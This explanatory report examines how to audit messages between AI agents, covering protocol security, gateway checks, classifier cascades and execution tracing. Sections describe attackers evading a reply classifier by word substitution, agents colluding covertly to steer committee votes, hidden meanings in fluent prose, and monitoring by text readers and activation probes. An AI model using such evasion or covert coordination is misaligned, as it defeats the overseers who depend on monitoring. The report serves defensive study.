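MCP makes some of these rules easier to apply because a gateway can read the method from a header (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the gateway applies a rule to the header alone, something still has to compare the header with the body, because a client could put a different method in each.

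A message such as "Skip the second inspection if you can" is harder to check, because a search for "skip" and "inspection" would find it but miss "one look is enough". The gateway can ask a language model to classify the text, but the model may be wrong. The insurer and the estimating firm could reduce the problem by agreeing that a waiver counts only in a structured field. Code can then compare that field with a list of agents allowed to grant waivers. The estimator's model would still have to ignore waivers in prose, and it might not always do so.

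The gateway should write its record before it forwards the message, so that a crash cannot leave a delivered message without an entry. The record should include the exact message, the authenticated sender, the card, the result of each check and the policy version. If a model judged the text, it should also include the model's name, instructions and answer. Recording refused messages is as important as recording forwarded ones, because the estimating firm will have no trace of the messages that were refused.

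When a gateway forwards a request, the auditor can lose the link between the request and the agent that made it. Suppose the estimating firm runs a gateway that acts as an MCP server towards its own agents and as a client towards the parts firm. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) forbids a server to accept or pass on tokens issued for another server, so the gateway must get its own token for the parts firm. This prevents one server from reusing a token at another, but the parts firm's log may then identify only the gateway and not the agent that made the request.

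### Reading A2A's binary form

A2A messages can also travel over gRPC, a system for calls between programs that normally sends compact binary data. The project defines A2A's data model in Protocol Buffers, a language for describing such data, and generates the JSON Schema from it, according to Tyk's *A2A protocol*. The JSON version of the request contains `"messageId": "msg-301"`, so the field's name travels with its value. In the binary version, the message identifier and the role look like this:

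```
0A 07 6D 73 67 2D 33 30 31
20 01
```

The byte `0A` means "field 1, preceded by its length". The length is 7, and the next seven bytes spell `msg-301`. On the second line, `20` means "field 4, a number", and the number is 1. Only the schema shows that field 1 is the message identifier, field 4 is the role, and role 1 is `ROLE_USER`. Without the schema, a program can pick out stretches of text but cannot tell a message identifier from a task identifier, and the 1 could be a quantity or the value "true". Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists these definitions.

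The gateway's copy of the schema must also be recent enough. If the sender uses a newer version with an extra field, standard Protocol Buffers software can pass that field on without interpreting it. A strict gateway rejects any message with an unknown field, but then one vendor's upgrade can stop traffic until the other vendor updates its gateway.

### What the protocols require

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, includes "insecure inter-agent communication" in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The category covers messages between agents that lack proper authentication, integrity checks or confidentiality. It also covers replay, in which somebody records a valid message and sends it again. Replaying an order for a bumper, for example, could result in a second one being ordered. A signature alone doesn't prevent this, because the copy has the same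 valid signature. Each message also needs a signed timestamp or one-time number, and the receiver needs a list of the numbers it has already accepted.

The table compares four protocols. The entries for IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) are based on *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025). The entries for the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which gives each agent an identifier linked to a public key, are based on *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026).

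| Protocol | Authentication | Message integrity | Replay protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, version 2026-07-28 | Optional; if used over the web, a token in every request | Left to TLS | No general rule for messages |
| A2A 1.0 | Required by the methods the server's card declares | Left to TLS; optional signature on the card only | Message identifiers, but no duty to refuse repeats |
| ACP, merged into A2A in 2025 | Bearer tokens or mutual TLS | Optional signatures on message parts | Depends on optional signed timestamps |
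| ANP | Identifier linked to a key | Signatures on core files; checks on other components may be incomplete | Not among the risks that Anbiaee and colleagues rated |

An older text of the specification on the A2A Protocol site requires servers to authenticate every incoming request according to what their agent card declares. But specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists security schemes among the card's optional fields, so a server may declare none, which weakens the rule. A2A also allows an API key in a request's web address, a place where MCP forbids access tokens. Web servers routinely log these addresses, so an auditor who collects the logs may also collect working credentials.

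Authorization was already optional in the previous version of MCP (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2025). When a firm uses it, the current version requires the client to name the server for which it wants a token, and the server to refuse tokens meant for any other. The client must also record which authorization server it chose and stop the login if the reply names a different one. These rules protect the token and the login, but they do not stop a client, or anyone with a copied token, from sending the same tool call twice.

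A gateway can add some replay protection by rejecting any message whose identifier the same sender has already used. But if a reply is lost, the claims agent may legitimately resend its request, and the gateway should then return the original reply rather than an error.

### Two security comparisons

Louck and colleagues compared A2A, ACP and CORAL and drew up a list of 14 weaknesses. In CORAL, agents exchange messages through a central server and can pay each other on a blockchain. The researchers ran CORAL's official server and made nine kinds of attack in each of 50 trials. For ACP, they wrote a simulation, also with 50 trials, and deliberately had it check only some signatures to imitate a lax installation. They judged A2A from earlier publications without testing it.

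The CORAL server rejected every altered or replayed message because it ties each message to a live connection. It also kept each session's data separate in all 50 trials. However, it accepted connections with a valid session identifier and the wrong access key, did not check whether an agent belonged to the session, and did not limit new sessions. The ACP simulation authenticated agents at its registry but failed to detect altered and replayed messages. This result is weak evidence about ACP with full signature checks, which Louck and colleagues expect to prevent tampering, but it does show the risk of making those checks optional.

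They combined the findings into an exposure score, with one point for each confirmed weakness and half a point for each partial one. A2A scored 12, ACP 9 and CORAL 7. I would put little weight on this ranking.

 

The A2A figure counts requirements missing from a specification, whereas some of CORAL's points are for faults in one server that its developers could fix. The paper's detailed table also marks only four of CORAL's weaknesses as confirmed, but CORAL's score includes five.

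Anbiaee and colleagues compared four protocols, MCP, A2A, ANP and Agora. Agora lets agents negotiate their own message formats. For each protocol, they rated twelve risks by multiplying likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 3, and counted a product of 6 or 9 as high. The ratings are expert judgements based on the protocols' designs, not on incidents. Most risks were rated high for MCP and Agora, and medium for A2A. ANP did best on identity, but no protocol was rated low on every risk.

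They also ran an MCP experiment in which two servers offered a payment tool with the same name and a client program had to choose the legitimate one. When the client took the first tool on the list, it was wrong in 0 of 100 trials if the legitimate server came first and in all 100 if it came second. When the two descriptions were identical and the client chose at random, it was wrong in 52 of 100 trials. The selection rules almost fully determine these results, so they do not measure how often real agents choose wrongly. The experiment does confirm that nothing in the tested MCP setup tied a tool's name to its provider.

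MCP's current authorization rules do not solve this problem, because a client that picks the wrong server can present a valid token for that server. A gateway can solve it for the tools it covers by keeping a list of which providers may offer each tool.

Later versions of A2A have closed some of the other gaps. Louck and colleagues criticise its unsigned cards, and Anbiaee and colleagues repeat the criticism, although the specification has allowed signatures since July 2025. Unsigned cards probably remained common after that, because A2A's Python library gained signing and verification only on 12 December 2025, through a change by sokoliva (2025), in *feat*. Version 1.0 also added support for declaring mutual TLS and removed two outdated login methods, according to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*. None of these changes adds signatures to individual messages.

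### Where a gateway falls short

A gateway can check only the messages that firms route through it. An agent with another way onto the internet can bypass it, so the insurer also has to block direct connections. Some handovers also bypass the gateway by design. Rosenberg and Jennings describe a "blind transfer", in which one agent redirects the user to another and takes no further part. If the claims agent handed the customer to the estimator this way, the rest of the conversation would not pass through the insurer's gateway.

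The gateway is a single point of failure for the messages it covers. An outage stops every job that depends on it unless staff open a bypass, and messages sent through the bypass go unrecorded. The gateway also lets one operator read customers' data from every claim.

*Security Analysis of Multi-agents Secured Communication and Limitations of Existing Protocols* (Zhang, 2026) adds that an intermediary with access to plain text can change, suppress or replay messages without detection. The proposed remedies include mandatory signatures, optional encryption of the content, and intermediaries that can route messages without reading them. Signatures would suit an audit well because the estimating firm could detect a change made at the insurer's gateway, but the gateway could not remove personal data from a message without breaking the signature. Encryption that excluded the gateway would prevent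 it from checking messages against the schema or most of the policy.

Both documents are Internet-Drafts, working papers submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Neither is a standard that a gateway could follow. Drafts are valid for at most six months and, under IETF rules, may be cited only as work in progress. Rosenberg and Jennings's version expired on 22 April 2026 and Zhang's on 20 July 2026.

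Each vendor may also run its own gateway with its own rules. The quote request would pass through the insurer's gateway and then the estimating firm's, while the parts lookup would pass through the gateways of the estimating firm and the parts firm. If the estimating firm's gateway refused a message that the insurer's had forwarded, the insurer would have a record of the message and an error code, but might have no record of which rule caused the refusal.

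## Reading messages written by a language model

A gateway's fixed checks don't cover the text part of `msg-301`, which the claims agent could have worded in many ways. To find a waived inspection or leaked bank details in prose, an auditor needs methods that work on wordings nobody has listed in advance. These methods all make mistakes, and on a busy system even a small error rate produces thousands of false alarms a day.

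### Why the wording varies

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

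Suppose the claims agent's model is choosing between "skip", "omit" and "waive", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, they are 87%, 12% and just under 2%. Each token also depends on all the earlier ones, so sampling one different token can change the rest of the message.

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit. That removes the random draw, but the same input can still produce different texts because computers round their results, and the order of additions affects the rounding. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites an analysis by He and the company Thinking Machines Lab that traces much of the variation to servers processing several customers' requests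 in one batch. A different batch size can change the order of the additions, so the claims agent's wording may depend on how many unrelated requests reached the server at the same time.

These differences are tiny and matter mainly when two tokens are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across batch sizes and several processors from NVIDIA and Huawei. The variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A model copying a claim number will probably produce the same digits on every server, but it may write "skip" on one and "omit" on another.

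*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how numerical nondeterminism affects test scores with BF16, a common 16-bit number format. The standard deviation of accuracy between otherwise similar setups ranged from 0 to 12.58 percentage points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and never exceeded 2.11 points on MATH500. The largest deviation is about four problems out of 30, so it reflects the small size of the test more than a collapse in the model's ability. But an auditor usually cares about a single message, where one changed token can matter.

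An operator can make the draws repeatable by fixing the seed of the random number generator. According to *The Token Not Taken*, eliminating the numerical differences also requires server software whose results don't depend on the batch. The insurer can't require the estimating firm's model provider to do either.

Changing the model version has a larger effect because it can alter the style of every message at once. The version number on the Agent Card applies to the agent, so the estimating firm may replace the underlying model or rewrite its instructions without changing that number.

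### One request in three wordings

Suppose the estimating firm normally inspects a car twice, and the claims agent wants to waive the second inspection. It could write any of these:

1. "Please quote for a new front bumper. Skip the second inspection if you can."
2. "What would a new front bumper cost? One look at the car is enough for us."
3. `{ "job": "replace front bumper", "inspections": 1 }`

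The keyword rule in the table matches messages that contain both "skip" and "inspection". The schema check requires the `inspections` field, if present, to be at least 2. The model-based reader is a language model given the message and the question "Does this ask for fewer than two inspections?"

| Wording | Keyword rule | Schema check | Model-based reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises the waiver | Misses it | Recognises it |
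| 2 | Misses it | Misses it | Probably recognises it |
| 3 | Misses it | Recognises it | Recognises it |

The keyword rule would also flag "Please don't skip the second inspection". The model-based reader does best here, but its output can vary for the same reasons the message can.

Suricata's detection signatures fail on prose in the same way as the keyword rule. Two requests with the same meaning but different wording also have different cryptographic signatures and hashes, so comparing these won't reveal that an agent asked for the same thing five times.

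Variation also complicates replay protection at a gateway. If a reply goes missing and the claims agent's software has its model rewrite the request, the new message may have a new identifier as well as new wording. If it does, the gateway can't recognise it as a repeat, and the estimator may start a second job. The software should therefore resend the stored message.

Rerunning the claims agent on its saved input gives an auditor evidence of what the agent tends to write, but only the stored text can establish what it wrote that day. If the agent suggests skipping the inspection in 40 of 100 reruns, the original suggestion was not a rare output. If it never does, the original log could still be accurate, because the model may have changed or the original output may have been an unlikely one.

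Many monitoring tools learn a baseline of normal traffic and flag departures from it. For model-written text, the baseline has to use features that stay stable when messages are reworded, such as message length, the tools requested, or the share of messages containing a waiver request. These features can all shift overnight when a vendor changes its model. An auditor who knows the date of the change can start a new baseline, which may save a week of investigating differences caused by the update.

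### Four ways of reading for meaning

Rules take the least compute of any method, and they always give the same answer for the same message. They suit facts with a fixed form, such as bank account numbers.

A small classifier learns from labelled examples to score each message, and the operator chooses the score above which it raises an alarm. One of the simplest kinds counts words and word pairs, gives more weight to rare ones (a scheme called TF-IDF) and combines the weighted counts into a score. Other classifiers are small language models. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, that screen requests to a larger model. Small classifiers are fast, but somebody has to collect the labelled examples. An insurer that wants to detect waived inspections will probably not find a ready-made classifier.

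When a language model judges messages, the operator writes the policy in plain language and can change it by editing a paragraph. The judge receives the policy and the message, and software can use the probability it assigns to the answer "Yes" as a score. The judge costs more per message than a small classifier. The message may contain text that influences the judge, so the judge shouldn't be able to approve anything.

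The fourth method compares a message with its stated task. Anthropic uses a similar method to stop people from getting weapons information from its Claude models. Its earlier system had one classifier for requests and another for replies, and attackers got past the reply classifier by having the model substitute innocent-sounding words. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads each reply together with its request. Testers who tried to break the old system found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries. Against the new one they found 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. The comparison is uncertain because two is a very small number and the systems guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the difference in models mattered much. The exchange classifier needed 50% more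 computation.

For the bumper claim, comparison is the most promising method so far. A judge that reads only "Front bumper with parking sensors: EUR 940" has no basis for flagging it. If it also has a vehicle record that lists no sensors, it can flag the contradiction. But no firm compared the two texts, and the finished quote omitted the sensors. If the insurer required every quote to name the exact part, it could run the comparison itself.

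### Tests on groups of agents

Most published tests of these methods use conversations between a person and a model. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested several of them on conversations between agents. They simulated committees of three to eight agents, all running the language model Qwen3-14B. The agents discussed a case in public for four rounds and then voted between two options, one of which the evidence supported.

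In 1,000 episodes, some agents had private instructions to steer the vote towards the other option without being noticed. Another 1,900 episodes contained no collusion, but many were designed to resemble it, with agents who coordinated honestly in private, openly preferred the weaker option, or refused the secret instructions. The table gives results before the vote, with each threshold set to allow false alarms in 1% of harmless episodes. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen collusive episode scores higher than a harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

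| Method | Attempts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF classifier | 20% | 0.68 |
| ModernBERT, a small trained language model | 18% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B as judge | 10% | 0.67 |
| Mistral-Small-24B as judge | 25% | 0.67 |
| Classifier using only which option each agent argued for | 5% | 0.68 |

Both judges scored much higher after the vote, with an AUROC of 0.97, but a rule that flagged any vote for the weaker option scored 0.990 without using the discussion. A test that includes the outcome of the vote therefore measures very little about how well a judge reads the discussion.

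Results before the vote were poor mainly because the public messages often contained no evidence. In 57% of the attempts, no colluding agent argued for the target option in public. Mohsin and Rahman treat the last row of the table as an upper bound on what a reader of the public record could find. But the other four methods all caught more, so it is at most a bound for readers that rely on the agents' stated positions. On a second task, reviewing flawed computer code, the same kind of classifier caught 36%.

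Mistral-Small-24B labelled each message's position, meaning the option it argued for. Three people, one of them Mohsin, checked 60 messages. Their majority agreed with the model on 97%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. It ranged from 0.73 to 0.94 between the model and each person, and from 0.70 to 0.94 between the people. The model therefore labelled positions about as well as people did, but it caught only a quarter of the attempts at secret coordination when used to judge those. A vendor that advertises high agreement between its judge and human reviewers should have to state the task on which agreement was measured.

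These tests did not include the largest commercial models, which might do better as judges, and the agents in them had been told to collude. Mohsin and Rahman tried a simple word-count classifier on another team's conversations, in which agents had started to coordinate openly without instructions, and it reached an AUROC of 0.89. Reading the text works reasonably well if the agents write down what they are doing.

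### From error rates to alarms

A hypothetical detector, far better than any in the table, checks a million messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. It detects 99% of the harmful ones and has a false-positive rate of 0.8%, the rate that ShieldNet reached on single traffic captures.

- True alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.008 ≈ 8,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 99 / 8,098 ≈ 1.2%

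In general, if h is the share of messages that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

(h × d) / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

Raising the detection rate d from 99% to 100% adds one true alarm a day. The false-positive rate matters far more because it applies to harmless messages, which make up nearly all the traffic. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one false alarm per 10,000 harmless messages.

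At two minutes per alarm, reviewing 8,098 alarms takes 270 hours, a full working day for about 34 people. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) note that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important ones. They add that reviewing an agent's decision takes knowledge of the business as well as skill at sorting alerts. Someone who has never handled a car insurance claim may not know whether a waived inspection is a problem.

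They recommend that companies monitor most heavily where a failure would do the most harm. The insurer could check every message that approves a payment or waives a check, and only a sample of routine price requests. This would also make a larger share of the alarms true, provided that harmful messages are more common among the payment and waiver messages. If 50 of the 100 harmful messages were among 20,000 payment and waiver messages, the same detector would raise about 50 true alarms and 160 false ones on those messages.

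The operator also can't easily find out what the detector misses. In the example, one harmful message a day goes unflagged among roughly 992,000. A reviewer who read a random 10,000 of these would have about a 1% chance of finding it. To measure the detection rate, the operator has to plant harmful messages as a test, and the result depends on how closely these resemble real ones.

### Screening in two stages

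Running a large model on every message takes a lot of compute. In two-stage screening, a lightweight classifier reads every message with a low threshold, so it flags nearly all harmful messages and many harmless ones. A more accurate classifier then reads only the flagged messages and decides which are harmful. The first stage can produce many false positives without blocking harmless messages, because its flags only trigger a second reading.

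If the first stage uses c₁ compute per message, the second uses c₂, and the first passes on a share e of the traffic, the average compute per message is c₁ + e × c₂. In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the more accurate second-stage one and passed on about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half the compute needed to run the accurate classifier on every message. The first stage accounted for about 77% of this average, so making it more efficient offered the most room for further savings.

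Their final system uses a linear probe as the first stage. As a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get a score. This takes almost no extra compute because the guarded model has already computed the activations. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% to the second stage. That stage combined the probe's score with a separate classifier's score, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of the traffic.

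Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at 23.7% for the first published system and roughly 1% for the newer system. The 1% estimate is for traffic to a different model, Claude Opus 4.0. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on the first system, explains that such estimates come from counting the tokens each classifier reads and writes. A judge that reasons before it answers can write hundreds of tokens, while a trained classifier writes at most one, so the judge's computation is harder to predict.

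A false-positive rate of 0.05% would cut the false alarms in the earlier example from 8,000 to 500 a day. If detection stayed at 99%, about one alarm in six would be real. However, the 0.05% rate comes from classifiers that Anthropic trained to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Text about making a nerve agent differs from ordinary traffic much more than an improper waiver differs from a proper one.

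The insurer probably couldn't get the computational overhead down to 1% either. A gateway has no access to the activations of the models that write the messages, so it can't use the probe. Cunningham and colleagues' cascade without a probe needed 27.8% of the computation of their older design, and the version with a probe needed 3.5%. The older design's overhead was 23.7%, which suggests an overhead of between 6% and 7% for the cascade without a probe.

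A cascade also misses any harmful message that its first stage fails to flag, as *Exstill* (2026) points out in a review of how AI companies screen their traffic. If the first stage flags 95% of harmful messages and the second detects 99% of those, the cascade detects 94%. *Exstill* also describes OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, a slower model that checks what smaller classifiers select and sometimes runs separately from the conversation to avoid delaying it. The delay hardly matters for an audit after the event, but a gateway that has to refuse a message before delivery must wait for the result.

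### Messages without an agreed human-readable form

All these methods assume that the reader knows the language of the text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents need free-form communication to handle tasks nobody planned for, and that the same freedom makes them harder to oversee.

Agora, one of the protocols in the security comparison above, lets agents settle a format while they work. As Anbiaee and colleagues describe it, its designers wanted to reconcile three aims that usually conflict: supporting many kinds of message, keeping communication cheap, and making the system easy to adopt. Agents agree on a Protocol Document, which describes how they will write a certain kind of message. Each document has a unique identifier, and agents that have never interacted can reuse it. No central authority holds the documents.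 An invented one for quote requests, and a message that follows it, might look like this:

```
Document:  claim | part | number of inspections (FB = front bumper)
Message:   C-8841|FB|1
```

The message is short, and ordinary code can read it. An auditor who has the document can find the waiver immediately and more reliably than in prose. The final 1 could mean almost anything without the document, so the auditor has to keep a copy with the messages, including each earlier version if the agents revised it. Anbiaee and colleagues note that Agora's design assumes cooperative agents and has no explicit threat model, so its designers have not set out which kinds of misuse it should withstand.

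Agents can also gradually develop shorthand that no document defines. If the estimator has handled 40 bumper claims for the same insurer, "same as last time, one look" may be clear to both agents. A language model can suggest what the phrase means, and the auditor can test the suggestion against what happened next, for example by counting the inspections in jobs where the phrase was used. This requires a long history, and one firm may not have all of it.

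Two models could exchange activations instead of text. The receiving model would take in numbers from the sender's internal state, either because the two models are identical or because someone has trained a converter between them. If that state has 4,096 numbers per layer and each takes 16 bits, one token at one layer fills about 8 kB. A2A could carry this, since a message part may hold raw bytes, but neither A2A nor MCP defines what such bytes would mean, and a judge would have no text to read. An auditor could measure the amount of data and watch what the receiver did afterwards, or require the sender to add a text version, though the text might not match the activations. Firms that rent closed models over the internet normally can't access the activations, which for now rules out this method for most communication between companies.

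Fluent prose can carry a second meaning that only its sender and receiver know. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that coordination may be indistinguishable from harmless conversation even to someone who can read every message. They chose to cover threats that multi-agent systems make possible, many of which are not yet widespread. Their argument implies that auditors can't be sure of finding every secret arrangement by reading messages, but it is not a reason to expect such an arrangement in an ordinary insurance claim.

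### Signals from inside a group of agents

A monitor can examine the activations of the models that wrote the messages when the text alone may not be enough. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a benchmark for testing this on groups of agents. Its main part has 50 committee scenarios, each with four agents. In the collusive version of each scenario, some agents first agree in a private channel to push a poor option. Rose and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate colluding from honest agents and used it to score every agent in a conversation.

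Rose and colleagues then combined the scores in several ways. "Peak Suspicion" takes the highest score in the group. "Deception Split" subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If four agents score 2.1, 1.8, 0.2 and −0.1, the peak is 2.1 and the split is 1.95 − 0.05 = 1.90. The peak works well when one agent stands out, and the split works well when exactly two do. The researchers know of no rule that works best for every size of colluding group and every strength of signal, and none did in their tests.

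The probes were also tested on six other kinds of task, such as code review and news writing, and on a card game in which two of the four players coordinated covertly. In the card game, the best method for each of four models reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Language models that read only the transcript could not distinguish runs with collusion from runs without it unless they were given examples. Claude Sonnet, given examples from the probes' training data, detected 11 of 20 collusive runs. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because an auditor would have to choose one method before knowing which was best. The sample of 20 games is also small.

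The agents in these tests had been told to collude. Rose and colleagues also used conversations from other researchers in which agents colluded without instructions. In one set, the coordination was mentioned in the transcripts of only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. The probes transferred only partially to such cases, so neither transcripts nor probes are dependable for detecting collusion that arises without instructions.

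In the main NARCBench test, every colluder had received secret instructions and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions alone. When Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instructions but refused to follow them, a NARCBench-style probe could not tell them from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). Before the vote, the probe caught about 6% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-positive rate.

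They then trained a probe with the refusing agents among its harmless examples. It caught 86% of attempts, far more than any reader of the text. But when they removed the instructions from the model's input and scored the same messages again, the probe's AUROC for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The inputs without instructions were unlike the probe's training data, which may explain part of the fall. Another probe, trained on agents that had all received the same instructions and chosen for themselves whether to collude, still had an AUROC of 0.73 without the instructions. The activations therefore seem to contain some trace of the decision, though this probe caught only 45% of attempts.

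A probe that mostly detects secret instructions could still be useful, for instance to find ones that an attacker had slipped into an agent's input. The probe also detected a collusive goal that Mohsin and Rahman had trained into some agents' models, with no instructions present. It separated these agents from others with an AUROC of 0.995. In business, however, nearly every agent has private instructions, and many coordinate for good reasons. Another published detector, which Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt for the test, flagged 76% of the agents that were coordinating honestly. An insurer could hardly use that detector on claims agents and estimators whose job is to coordinate.

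Continuous monitoring adds another source of false alarms. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a harmless group has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checks. Rose and colleagues describe a remedy from statistics. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. After each round, it multiplies the score by a measure of the new evidence, which is designed to average at most 1 when nobody is colluding. It raises an alarm if the score reaches 100. Ville's inequality implies that a harmless group has at most a 1% chance of ever causing an alarm, however long the conversation.

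The guarantee depends on knowing how harmless groups score, and those scores change with the task. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between the committee and code-review tasks without changing its threshold, the false-positive rate rose from a nominal 1% to 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. They found that they could reset the threshold using only harmless conversations from the new task.

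An outside auditor rarely has the access these probes need. A probe needs the activations of each agent it scores, and companies that offer closed models over the internet don't normally share them. If the insurer and the estimating firm use different providers, neither provider has the activations for the whole group. A probe also works only for the model it was trained on, so the auditor would need one for each model and a way to make their scores comparable. In Mohsin and Rahman's tests, all the agents in a group ran the same model.

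A provider could run the probe itself and give the auditor only the scores. It wouldn't have to store the activations, because it could recompute them if it kept the same version of the model and the exact text the model read and wrote. The auditor would have to trust the provider's choice of training examples and threshold, and would need some proof that each score belonged to the right message.

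## Recording what each agent does

Behavioural logging can record what happened between the price lookup and the finished quote. The estimating firm's software keeps an ordered record of the agent's activity, including its model calls, tool calls, messages, files and network connections. Network sensors and gateways cannot record this step because it took place inside the firm's software.

A trace consists of spans, each of which records one timed step of a job. All the spans of one job share an identifier. Engineers used traces to find slow or broken parts of web services before they used them to examine agents, and much of the tooling also works for agents.

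### The estimator's trace

This invented trace covers the bumper quote. It leaves out the inspections to keep the list short.

```
Span  Parent  Start     Step              Result
s1    none    10:02:09  message received  msg-301, from the insurer
s2    s1      10:02:09  guardrail         waiver refused, request allowed
s3    s1      10:02:10  model call        asks for part_price
s4    s1      10:02:11  tool call         "Front bumper with parking sensors: EUR 940"
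s5    s1      10:02:12  model call        "Replace and paint front bumper. Total EUR 1,300."
s6    s1      10:02:14  message sent      task-52 completed, with quote-1
```

Span s1 opens when `msg-301` arrives and closes after the reply, so it contains the other five spans. It should hold the message's exact text and the sender's identity as the server authenticated it. It has no parent because the insurer's software did not pass along a trace identifier.

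A guardrail is a check, made by code or by another model, that can stop or change a step. In s2, the guardrail refused the suggestion to skip the second inspection because the claims agent was not on the firm's list of agents that may waive one. Like a gateway's record, the guardrail's span needs the exact text, the verdict and the version of the rule. Without the version, an auditor can't tell whether the check was faulty or correctly applied a rule that the firm has since changed.

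The input to the model call s3 consists of the firm's instructions, the insurer's message and the list of tools. The output is a request to call `part_price` with "front bumper, hatchback 2021". The tool call is s4. Both spans have s1 as their parent, so the parent field doesn't connect them to each other. They are connected by a call identifier that appears in both the model's request and the tool span.

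The input to s5 includes "with parking sensors" and the output does not, so this model call dropped the detail. The firm can also use the log to test whether the €940 went into the total, by rerunning s5 with €390, the price of the plain bumper, in its place. If the total drops to about €750 in nearly every rerun, the quote depended on the price from the tool.

Most spans need the same few fields:

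| Field | Example from s5 | Audit question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity and version | repair-estimator, 2.1.0 | Who acted? |
| Trace and parent | Quote job, s1 | Which job did the step belong to? |
| Start and end | 10:02:12 to 10:02:14 | What could the agent have known by then? |
| Model version | The exact version that answered | Would the same model do this again? |
| Input, or its hash | Instructions, message, tool result | What had the agent been asked and told? |
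| Result | The quote | What did the step produce? |

The auditor also needs the guardrail's verdict, the rule it applied, and the delegation record that the rule relied on, because the other fields don't establish whether the agent had authority to act.

A firm that doesn't want to store customers' text can store a hash instead, which is a short value computed from the text that changes if even a comma changes. If the insurer later produces its copy of `msg-301`, comparing that copy's hash with the stored one will show whether the estimator received the same text. If nobody kept the text, the hash can't be used to restore it. A hash also doesn't hide a short, predictable input such as a claim number, because anyone can hash every possible claim number and look for the match. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov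 and colleagues, 2026) presents a tracing tool that records a message identifier, a short preview and a hash on both the sending and the receiving span, so that an auditor can match the two.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes formats and software for recording how programs run. Its semantic conventions are agreed names for the fields in these records, so an auditor doesn't have to translate every vendor's log by hand. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a `create_agent` span for setting up an agent and an `invoke_agent` span for calling one. The fields include the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation and the model. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* adds spans for single model calls and an `execute_tool` span for tool calls.

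OpenTelemetry's conventions record the model requested separately from the model that responded, for example `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613`. The second name is the useful one for an audit because a provider may switch a general name to a newer version. The provider field is less reliable because the recording software fills it in as best it can, and a service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format may be running another company's model.

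OpenTelemetry marks all its spans for generative AI as "Development", so their names can still change. The documents above are also an older version of the conventions. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* sends readers to a separate repository, which took over the conventions in June 2026, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). On 21 August the repository still had the Development label and had no official release. Wang lists operations for planning and whole workflows, and separate conventions for MCP clients and servers, but none for A2A.

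The older text has no operation for a guardrail decision, and Wang's overview doesn't list one either, so vendors invent their own. NVIDIA's guardrail software, for instance, can write a span called `guardrails.request` that contains the caller's input and output.

Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's naming conventions replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to Greptime (2026). OpenTelemetry tells makers of recording software that used version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old names unless the operator opts in to the new ones. Two agents at one firm may therefore record the same provider under different field names, and a search for only one name will miss records that use the other.

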